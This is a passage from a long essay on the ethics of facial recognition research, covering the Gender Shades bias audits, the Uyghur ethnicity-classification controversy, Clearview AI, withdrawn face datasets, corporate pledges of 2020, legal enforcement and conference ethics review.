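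Researchers test such programs on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard benchmark and 86.2 percent of another, so a program could fail badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

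In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each program assigned to the wrong sex.

| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
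| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The 6.0 for Face++ and lighter-skinned women is probably a slip, since the other totals in the paper imply a figure nearer 10.)

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the benchmark and accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of each program's mistakes. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and fairly uniform. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. They didn't conclude that skin colour was the whole cause, since the programs' training photographs may also have contained too few faces of certain shapes, or too few examples of how women in some countries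 present themselves.

A 2012 study by Klare and colleagues had already found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Gender Shades looked at sex and skin type together and named the companies. Its release was planned much like responsible disclosure in computer security. Buolamwini sent the companies a version of the results that named none of them on 19 December 2017. *The New York Times* covered the study on 9 February 2018, two weeks before the conference presentation.

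Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They compared the error rates for the best-served and worst-served of the four groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
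| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the original study had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in a little over six months. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that naming a company prompts it to improve. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving without being named. The three companies may also have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait, because the 2018 paper described the benchmark well enough for anyone to rebuild it. IBM's effort to make its training data more varied created a different problem, because it built the Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to help train face recognition.

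### Amazon's objections

In July 2018, before the auditors tested Amazon's program, Rekognition, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with 25,000 police mug shots. The program wrongly matched 28 members. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, replied that the ACLU hadn't published its method or data and that police should set a higher confidence threshold, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech*. A confidence threshold is the score below which a user ignores the program's answer.

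Wood gave a longer answer in January 2019, the day after Raji and Buolamwini's results became public. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he objected that they had tested facial analysis, which guesses general features such as sex or whether someone is smiling, rather than facial recognition, which matches one face with another. He wrote that the two rely on different technology and training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed, calling them "as different as apple trees and apple sauce" in its *Note to Press* (2019).

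Wood's distinction is real, but it doesn't answer the ACLU's test, which used matching. In early April at least 25 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, published a letter defending the audit. They argued that bias in one kind of system is a reason to worry about the other, as Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported. This was an inference at the time, but later that year NIST tested 189 matching algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. NIST's result covers the industry rather than Rekognition in particular, but it makes Wood's objection look much weaker.

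Wood also complained that the researchers hadn't said which confidence threshold they used. Thresholds do affect measured error rates. IBM counted only answers that its program gave with at least 99 percent confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 16.97 percent. Amazon recommended a 99 percent threshold for police work. But according to Biometric Update, the Washington County sheriff's office, which used Rekognition, told reporters that it neither set nor used a threshold. A test that counts every answer is therefore closer to how at least one police customer worked.

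Amazon had released an improved version in November 2018, after the test. Wood wrote that its accuracy did not differ significantly between six ethnic groups on more than 12,000 images, but he gave no error rates for any of them. He also reported that Rekognition made no false matches at the 99 percent threshold when Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces. This result is less impressive than it sounds because a strict threshold also misses more true matches, and Wood didn't say how many.

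Buolamwini conceded nothing on the figures, but her most important reply did not depend on them. In Buolamwini (2019), *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, she argued that police and other customers could abuse the technology however accurate it was, since a better program would also be a better tool for surveillance. The researchers' letter likewise asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, and warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, according to VentureBeat. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*, noted that the signatories included experts at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which compete with Amazon. Amazon paused police sales in June 2020, after protests over racial injustice had spread across the United States.

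### Classifying Uyghur faces

Gender Shades criticised programs for failing on some groups, while other papers aimed to identify people's ethnicity. In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of a face that best separate three minorities in China. They took over 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, 100 each of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean ethnicity. The most useful parts were T-shaped regions. The best of these, covering the eyes, nose and mouth, identified ethnicity with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The same regions worked poorly for recognising individuals, so the method was useful only for sorting people by ethnicity.

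China was then holding around a million people, most of them Uyghurs, in camps in the Xinjiang region, and its police were buying cameras that raise an alert when someone who looks Uyghur walks past. Coda Story, which investigates authoritarian uses of technology, found no evidence that police had used this paper, but Wang and colleagues had named border control and public security as applications.

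Hardly anyone noticed the paper until the end of May 2019, when a doctoral student, Os Keyes, posted its abstract on Twitter with a sarcastic comment. The journal's editor, Witold Pedrycz, replied that the paper had gone through a stringent editorial process, and that neither the editors nor the publisher, Wiley, supported harmful uses. Similar work had been accepted through normal academic channels for years. In 2017 the IEEE published a paper on a database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh faces, and in 2018 three prominent US-based researchers, including Anil Jain of Michigan State University, were special guests at a biometrics conference in Xinjiang's capital. Coda Story's *Influential US scientist under fire for Xinjiang links* (2019) reported that Uyghur activists called on universities to review such ties.

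Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, pursued Wiley over the paper for years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Moreau and colleagues ask Wiley to retract the paper, and Wiley declines |
| December 2019 | Wiley promises to reconsider, after coverage in *Nature* and *The New York Times* |
| September 2020 | Wiley publishes an expression of concern about the data |
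| August 2021 | Curtin University in Australia finds that its professor Wanquan Liu, a co-author, breached the national research code, and asks for a retraction |
| January 2022 | Wiley removes Curtin's name from the paper and leaves the paper in print |
| March 2024 | Wiley adds to its expression of concern |

In November 2019, Wiley defended the paper mainly by saying that it described a technology and not its application. It added that the field "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects", according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. This second argument, familiar from Gender Shades, doesn't fit the paper, because Buolamwini and Gebru wanted existing products to work equally well for everybody, whereas Wang and colleagues' program produced ethnic labels.

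Wiley's formal steps all dealt with paperwork, and the journal never ruled on whether anyone should build an ethnicity detector. The note that Wiley published under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), says that the Chinese university had approved the research but Curtin had not. IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, found that the Chinese approval was dated two months after the paper reached the journal, and that the consent form didn't tell students that the study was about identifying ethnicity. *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) deals with the date of the photographs. The researchers had said they took them in 2014, but images from the same set seemed to have appeared in a 2010 paper.

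Journals already had a consent rule, so they applied it more widely, much as Congress had built on the existing review committees after Tuskegee. The IEEE retracted a separate paper based on the same faces because the database no longer existed and the paper's authors hadn't answered when asked about consent. In February 2024, after Moreau complained, another Wiley journal withdrew 17 genetics papers from China, citing "inconsistencies" between the research and its consent documents, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Springer Nature told The Bookseller in December 2019 that it would clarify that its consent rules covered biometric data and would apply them to conference proceedings. Elsevier was developing guidelines for facial recognition research.

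Several scholars of the region thought this missed the point. Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University told Times Higher Education (*Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution*, 2020) that people in Xinjiang would agree to anything to keep their families out of the camps. If she is right, a signed form is little evidence that someone agreed freely, and a rule about consent can't replace a rule about which studies are acceptable. Critics of the Dalian paper got a university to find misconduct, but by then Liu had resigned and become a professor at one of China's leading universities.

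### Predicting crime from a face

In May 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly predict from a photograph whether someone was likely to be a criminal, with 80 percent accuracy and no racial bias. Even if that were true, the software would be nearly useless. Suppose one person in a hundred is a criminal and the software is right 80 percent of the time about both criminals and everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 80 criminals and wrongly flag 1,980 others, so about 96 percent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

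The following month a group of academics and activists, the Coalition for Critical Technology, published an open letter urging Springer Nature not to publish the paper, and more than 1,000 researchers and other experts signed it. The coalition mainly argued that the software learns from records of arrests and convictions, not from any direct measure of criminality, and that those police and court decisions carry racial bias. A program could therefore match the records equally well for every race and still reproduce the bias. The publisher replied that it had already rejected the paper, so the letter may not have affected the decision.

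By 2020 the objection was at least three years old. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 paper mentions a 2016 study on the same theme and a company that claimed to spot terrorists by their faces, and it cites a 2017 article by other researchers on the dangers of such work. In 2020 more people were willing to sign on to the objection, and they now demanded that a publisher refuse the work outright. Moreau had already asked a publisher for much the same thing over a paper on Uyghur faces, but with less support and after the paper was in print.

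### Clearview AI

In January 2020 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported that Clearview AI, a little-known startup, had copied about three billion photographs from public websites and was selling a search engine for faces. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to their sources. New Jersey barred its police from using the app that month, and Twitter, LinkedIn and YouTube soon sent letters demanding that the company stop. By March there were reports that investors and clients had used the app on dates and at parties. In May the ACLU sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to obtain consent before collecting people's biometric data.

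Clearview was a company, so no university or conference had to answer for it. But academics had also gathered faces from the web without asking the people in them. MegaFace, the largest public collection of faces when Gender Shades appeared, came from Flickr, and Amazon's million comparison faces in 2019 came from MegaFace. Turk's talk mentions Adam Harvey, an artist in Berlin who was tracing where ten such research datasets had come from and who had used them. Several owners withdrew their datasets. Harvey's project, MegaPixels, dealt with researchers' own conduct, so the people who had built the datasets could hardly dismiss it as somebody else's scandal.

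### Insiders who went to the newspapers

These cases are hard to divide into external scandal and internal deliberation. Buolamwini, Gebru, Keyes and Moreau were all researchers, and Gender Shades was a peer-reviewed conference paper, a normal way for a field to deliberate. But its results reached the public through a newspaper, and Buolamwini (2019) submitted written testimony to Congress in May 2019. The researchers produced the evidence, arranged for outsiders to see it, and used the reaction to pressure companies. Treating the companies' responses as the effect of a scandal leaves out the two years of research before it.

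The critics mostly worked at some distance from the people they criticised. Buolamwini and Gebru presented their audit at a new conference on fairness, not at one of the main computer vision meetings. Specialists had reasons to keep quiet. Dave Churchill, a Canadian computer scientist, told Coda Story that a researcher achieves little by speaking out against the Chinese government and has a lot to lose. In *Beyond face value*, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the worldwide turn against facial recognition to years of work by researchers and small institutes, including Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji.

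Private persuasion mostly failed here. Wiley rejected Moreau's request in September 2019 and agreed to reconsider in the week that *The New York Times* and *Nature* covered the subject. This supports the view that institutions respond to public exposure, as the Tuskegee officials did. It is weaker evidence that exposure changes researchers' own beliefs, because the researchers who forced the issue had made up their minds beforehand.

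### What the field believed by late 2020

In November 2020, *Nature* published a survey of 480 researchers who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them from Europe or North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* gives most of the figures. As with the 2015 surveys, nobody had asked the same questions before the controversies, so the answers show what researchers thought at the time but not how much their views had changed.

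The respondents agreed most about vulnerable groups. Some 71 percent said that face research on them was or might be unethical, while about a quarter thought it acceptable if the subjects consented. They were much more divided over the photographs used in their own research. Only 193 of the 480, or 40 percent, said that researchers should get informed consent from the people pictured. Nearly 20 percent thought researchers could use any picture they found online, according to ID Tech Wire, and others thought it enough to follow the image's licence. Perhaps people condemn abuses more readily when they would never commit them themselves. Almost none of the respondents were likely to photograph Uyghur students, but many probably used photographs from the web. The harm to Uyghurs was also far easier to see than harm to someone whose holiday picture ended up in a training set.

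Slightly under half of respondents wanted an ethics board to approve facial recognition research, and about a quarter said it depended on the study. Far fewer trusted such boards to review the research well. About 15 percent opposed all research on inferring sensitive traits such as sexuality or ethnicity from faces, and over 40 percent would require informed consent for such research. A small majority wanted peer reviewers to consider ethics.

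They were more cautious about the technology's use than about research. More than 40 percent supported a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition, and the smallest group wanted no further regulation. More than half were uncomfortable with private companies or government agencies using the technology, but most were fairly comfortable with its use for airport checks, unlocking phones and police forensic work.

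Jain, who had been a guest at the Xinjiang conference, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange". Chelsea Barabas of MIT disagreed, calling it negligent to design a face algorithm for medicine without considering what the police might do with it. In an editorial the same week, *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*, Nature complained that AI ethics guidelines were mostly principles that researchers struggled to put into practice. Medicine, by contrast, had agreed norms and ways of holding people to account.

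That same month, Turk put the questions to the people they most concerned, at the Face and Gesture (FG) conference. He asked what permission researchers need for images of people's faces, and whether they may do research that others could later use unethically. He also asked whether denouncing bad uses was enough, and which practices the field had always treated as routine might now be unacceptable. He didn't consider "We just do research" a valid excuse or think that adding an ethics course would solve the problem, and he called the technology companies' recent pauses largely symbolic.

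Turk did not propose a ban, and he thought that uncritical optimism and wholesale rejection of the technology were both probably useless. His most concrete suggestion drew on NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that was about to start requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. He asked whether FG could or should do something similar.

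## What became of withdrawn face datasets and company pledges

In the spring of 2019, Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford University each stopped distributing a well-known dataset of images of people. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised to limit their sales of facial recognition. These were the most concrete concessions that critics of facial recognition won, and enough time has passed to apply the five-year test to both.

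### How researchers built the three datasets

Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 as training data for a competition to recognise a million people by their faces. Its researchers listed a million names, chose 100,000 of them and collected about 10 million photographs through search engines. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) explains that the "celebrities" were people notable on the internet, including some private individuals. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Adam Harvey, the Berlin artist who traced the dataset, counts 798 journalists in it and 107 photographs of Bruce Schneier, a security writer who had read the Snowden documents. Microsoft also published the other 900,000 names so that researchers could find pictures of those people. A laboratory linked to SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, used that list to gather about 7 million pictures of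 285,000 more people.

DukeMTMC was a video dataset for research on tracking people from one camera to the next. One day in March 2014, eight cameras on Duke's campus recorded about 2,000 people walking between classes. The university's review board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request, according to Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the video on a public website. One of them said that they had put up posters and that nobody had asked to be left out.

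Stanford researchers made the Brainwash dataset by saving 11,917 images from the webcam livestream of a San Francisco café of the same name and marking 81,973 heads in them. The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020) describes the surviving clips, in which customers order coffee and muffins with no sign that they know they are being recorded.

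### Exposure and withdrawal

Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace looked up the papers that cited each dataset, checked which ones had used the images, and mapped where the researchers worked. China's National University of Defense Technology, which the military controls, had used all three datasets. Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of the verified citations of DukeMTMC, nearly half, and American researchers for 57. The Financial Times worked with Harvey on the feature that brought this to a wide audience, *Who's using your face?* (2019).

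Duke's review board investigated after the press reports, and the university closed the website on 25 April 2019. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in the student newspaper and wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition. Stanford's catalogue entry for the *Brainwash dataset* (Stewart, 2015) gives no reason for the withdrawal beyond the depositor's request. Microsoft closed its site without an announcement. It told the Financial Times that the site had been run by an employee who had since left, and that it was closed "because the research challenge is over" (*Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, reprinted in The Irish Times). Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it more likely that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European data protection law. Microsoft said it wasn't aware of any such problem.

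Only Duke admitted that anyone had broken a rule. Its board had set sensible conditions but apparently did not check whether they were being followed until journalists asked five years later. Microsoft's explanation had worse consequences, because researchers who accepted it had no reason to stop using the photographs.

### Counting the papers

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, a 2021 Princeton University study by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, measured how well the withdrawals had worked. From a list of 54 datasets of faces and people, the researchers chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the most cited of those that had been withdrawn, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 benchmark that was still available. They then listed the datasets and models that other people had made from each one, collected the papers citing any of these, and read a sample of 946 to see which had used the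 data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or something made from it | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 |
| Papers read that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original still available | Yes | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available | 5 | 2 |
| Public repositories with trained models | 20 | 0 |

The sample covers about a fifth of the papers, so the 2020 figures imply roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in the year after their owners withdrew them. Peng and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they kept finding derived datasets they hadn't listed, but some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before the withdrawals. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the group had found at least 135 papers that used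 the Duke data after the takedown, at least 116 of which used a derived version.

### How a withdrawn dataset survives

The history of MS-Celeb-1M shows how this happens:

1. People keep copies. In June 2019, the month after Harvey noted the site's closure, the full dataset appeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research. By 10 June people in at least nine countries were sharing it.
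2. Other researchers clean the copy and rename it. The original contained many wrong labels, so successive teams removed bad images. One result, MS1MV3, has 5.1 million images of 93,000 people. A reader who sees that name in a paper may not know where the faces came from.
3. A competition makes the new version standard. In 2019 Imperial College London and the face recognition group InsightFace offered a cleaned version as training data for a contest at a leading computer vision conference, with prizes from Huawei and another company.
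4. Developers publish models trained on it. Anyone can then use what the program learned from the photographs without ever having them. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found kept that restriction.
5. Later researchers need the same data to compare their results with earlier ones.

Even Microsoft, which owned MS-Celeb-1M, used the dataset again after withdrawing it. In November 2019, its researchers posted a paper on a program for reading facial movements that they had trained on the dataset, and they released a smaller version of the dataset with the paper.

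A clearer withdrawal might have worked better, but there is little evidence for this. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six withdrawn or altered datasets. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies, but it kept circulating. The University of Washington retired MegaFace in 2020, saying its goals had been met and upkeep was a burden. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) later described MegaFace as accessible and ethically collected.

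### Training on the same faces in 2026

Some researchers still use withdrawn face datasets. *FunFace* (2026) trained a face recognition program on two cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. Its ethics statement notes the withdrawal and says the data was used "to enable fair comparison with prior work". That seems to have been the only reason, since the program did better on all the difficult tests when trained on WebFace4M, a different collection. One of those tests, SurvFace, includes people from the Duke footage, according to Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset*, but the ethics statement mentions only MS-Celeb.

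Other researchers are still improving the data. Neves (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, removed duplicates and unusable images from MS1MV3, merged pairs of labels that belonged to the same person, and plans to publish the corrected lists. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, uses MS1MV2, MegaFace and two other collections, and acknowledges that nobody had asked the people in them for individual consent. Ten years ago such a paper probably would not have mentioned consent, so what researchers say has changed somewhat. These examples can't show whether use of the data has risen or fallen since 2020.

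Switching datasets also does little for the people pictured. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared the 93,431 people in MS1MV3 with those in WebFace42M, the larger collection from which WebFace4M comes, and flagged 82,780 of them (89 percent) as appearing in both. A researcher who replaces the withdrawn data with WebFace42M is therefore still training on most of the same people, along with many others, and nobody asked for their consent for either dataset.

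Researchers had been asking for consent less often for decades before the controversies. Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed more than 130 face datasets compiled over 43 years and found that researchers had largely abandoned consent as they sought more data, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide*. *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023) audited existing datasets and gave 89 percent of them a score of 0 or 1 for regulatory compliance.

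Artificial faces only partly solve the consent problem, because the programs that generate them usually learn from real ones. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) names CASIA-WebFace as one common source. It contains nearly half a million pictures from the film site IMDb, and nobody asked the people in them for permission. DigiFace-1M, by contrast, was built from face scans of people who had agreed. In November 2025, Sony AI released FHIBE, a benchmark of 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from about 80 countries. That is enough for testing a program for bias, but it is about a thousandth of the size of MS-Celeb-1M, which explains why researchers who train programs haven't followed Sony AI's example.

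Several groups have proposed procedures for retiring a dataset. Luccioni and colleagues want a public report giving the reasons, a timeline, a route for appeals, and a central register that conferences can check. Peng and colleagues would have program committees require authors to list their datasets, justify them and confirm that nobody has withdrawn them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) assigns much of this work to the sites that host data, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) would let governments or industry bodies retire a dataset whose creators have disappeared. Researchers were still proposing much the same register three years after Luccioni and colleagues did, which suggests that the field still had none in general use.

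### The pledges of June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their pledges within three days of each other, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software and opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology, to give Congress time to pass rules. Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could still use it. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

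Microsoft had the least to change, because it had already refused to sell facial recognition to a police force in California, according to Engadget's *Microsoft discreetly wiped its massive facial recognition database* (2019). Its pledge also lasted. In 2022 it began to vet customers for its face service and withdrew features that guessed emotions. In May 2024, four years after the pledge and with the national law still not passed, it barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

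Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 "until further notice". In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search seized images for such things as weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that its moratorium was still in place, and described it as covering police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. That is narrower than "police use" and leaves room for much work with federal agencies. In December 2025 Amazon also began offering American customers a feature on its Ring doorbells that recognises familiar visitors, who can't easily refuse to be scanned.

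IBM's 2020 letter said only that the company no longer offered "general-purpose" facial recognition software. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching for the police. IBM replied that the system was not for mass surveillance and so was consistent with the letter. On a literal reading IBM was right, though few people who praised the letter would have expected the contract.

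Meta, then called Facebook, made no pledge about face recognition in June 2020. In November 2021 it shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. By October 2024 it was testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to let wearers of its smart glasses identify people they look at.

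The two police bans have held as the companies now define them, while the broadest-sounding promise has been the easiest to evade. The bans probably restricted police less than the headlines implied, because American police bought most of their face recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which made no similar promise.

### From papers to patents

A company can refuse to sell a product while its researchers publish methods that end up in someone else's product. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied this link between research and its applications in *Nature* in 2025, using more than 19,000 papers from a long-running computer vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Nature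 Asia (2025). The papers often referred to those people as "objects", which makes the application harder to spot.

The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The preprint Kalluri (2023) counted more than 11,000 surveillance patents that used the research. It also found that at 74 percent of institutions with papers cited in patents, most of those papers were cited in surveillance patents. Birhane described surveillance in the field as "pervasive and normalised" in LatestLY's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents* (2025).

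The study is good evidence against the view that only a few bad papers cause the trouble, but weaker evidence of how much each paper contributed. Patent lawyers and examiners add citations for legal reasons, and companies never build many of the inventions they patent. Computer vision also grew enormously over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers need not mean a larger share. Because the comparison ends with the 2010s, it provides almost no evidence about whether researchers changed course after the controversies of 2018 to 2020.

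### What law can reach

Clearview's face search engine became public knowledge in 2020. The company made no voluntary concession comparable to Duke's or Microsoft's, so its case is the best test of whether compulsion works.

| Year | Authority or case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Data protection regulators in Italy, Greece and France | Fines of €20 million each; France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied |
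| 2022 | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Fine of £7.5 million; a tribunal overturned it in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator did have jurisdiction |
| 2022 | ACLU lawsuit in Illinois | Settlement that stops Clearview selling its database to most private companies in the US, and to Illinois police for five years |
| 2024 | Dutch data protection regulator | Fine of €30.5 million |
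| 2025 | US class action | Settlement giving the people pictured a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million |

Clearview has no office in the European Union and disputes that EU law applies to it. The privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria in October 2025, says that Clearview has ignored most of the decisions. The Dutch regulator put Clearview's database at more than 30 billion pictures in 2024, roughly ten times its size in early 2020. The American cases involved less money but achieved more because they changed whom the company could sell to.

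Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban would cover a database like Clearview's but probably not another MS-Celeb-1M, since the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude collections used only to train or test a model without identifying anyone. The EU's data protection rules, which Veale had in mind in 2019, still apply to such a collection.

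American law has bigger gaps. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) notes that the consent law the ACLU used in Illinois applies even to public pictures, but most states have no such rule. An ACLU lawyer told The Stanford Daily in 2020 that they knew of no law against collecting images as the Brainwash researchers had. When Illinois residents sued Amazon and Microsoft for using IBM's Diversity in Faces photographs, a federal judge ruled for the companies in 2022 because the conduct had not taken place in Illinois.

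Voluntary withdrawal stops the owner from distributing a dataset but does little about existing copies. A fine can be enforced only against a company with assets in the right country. The US Federal Trade Commission used a more fitting remedy after Cambridge Analytica, when it required Aleksandr Kogan to destroy both the Facebook data and the algorithms derived from it. That remedy would be harder to apply to MS-Celeb-1M. Kogan was one man with one company, but versions of MS-Celeb-1M and models trained on them are spread across universities and firms in many countries, and most of the researchers involved never dealt with Microsoft.

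## Ethics review at AI and computing conferences since 2018

Microsoft could not reach most of the researchers who kept using its withdrawn photographs, but conferences could, because they can reject papers or demand changes. Since 2018, several have used that power to promote the norm that authors should state the harm their work might do.

### The proposal of March 2018

The Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger computer scientists within the ACM, proposed the norm in a blog post at the end of March 2018. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, who chaired the group, wrote the post with 11 colleagues. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2021), a later reposting of the text, compared computing to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects.

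"It's Time to Do Something," published in 2018 by the ACM Future of Computing Academy, asked peer reviewers to require that every paper and grant proposal discuss its likely bad effects as well as its good ones, with evidence for both. A paper on predicting illness from social media posts, for example, would have to address privacy and how insurers might use the predictions. Reviewers could reject a paper that misrepresented its effects. If the harm seemed to outweigh the benefit, researchers would be expected to suggest technologies or laws that might correct the balance. If a project still looked harmful, funders would be very critical of the grant proposal, but conferences would publish the paper. Universities would consider a record of antisocial research in hiring and promotion.

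The Cambridge Analytica story broke less than two weeks before the post appeared, but the plan to use peer review came out of several months of discussion. Many members of the group had agreed at its first meeting, in June 2017, that the field had to do more about the downsides of its work. Two of the post's 38 references are *New York Times* stories about Cambridge Analytica, dated 18 and 19 March. Both appear among other sources on privacy, so Hecht and colleagues probably added them to an argument they had already worked out. Most of the harms they listed, such as jobs lost to automation, faked video and the low pay of crowd workers, had nothing to do with Facebook profiles.

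The press did influence the proposal more generally. Hecht and colleagues wrote that one glance at the news showed what their field was leaving out. To decide which harms an author must discuss, they suggested starting with any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. The press was covering the proposal itself by that summer, when *The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018) reported Hecht's warning that computing risked joining the oil and tobacco industries.

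### Questions for the human-computer interaction committee

SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group for human-computer interaction, had already set up a small working group on ethics in 2016, which grew into a research ethics committee. The committee advises conference program chairs who ask about a submission, but the chairs are free to ignore its advice.

In 2019 the committee received ten enquiries, mostly about methods. Program chairs asked how much researchers should pay crowd workers, for instance, and whether they could use data that had leaked from hacked websites. By the following year more of them were asking whether certain research should exist at all. Katie Shilton, who chaired the committee and had studied the Menlo Report, sorted these cases into four kinds:

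- technology that somebody could easily turn against a population, such as facial recognition or location tracking
- programs that force people into categories that may not fit them, such as gender or sexual orientation
- automated weapons
- tools for faking news, voices or images.

University review boards couldn't help much with such questions, because US policy tells them not to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Shilton also found these cases much harder than questions of method. The committee could object to a study's methods, but it had few agreed standards for telling researchers not to do the study at all.

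### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

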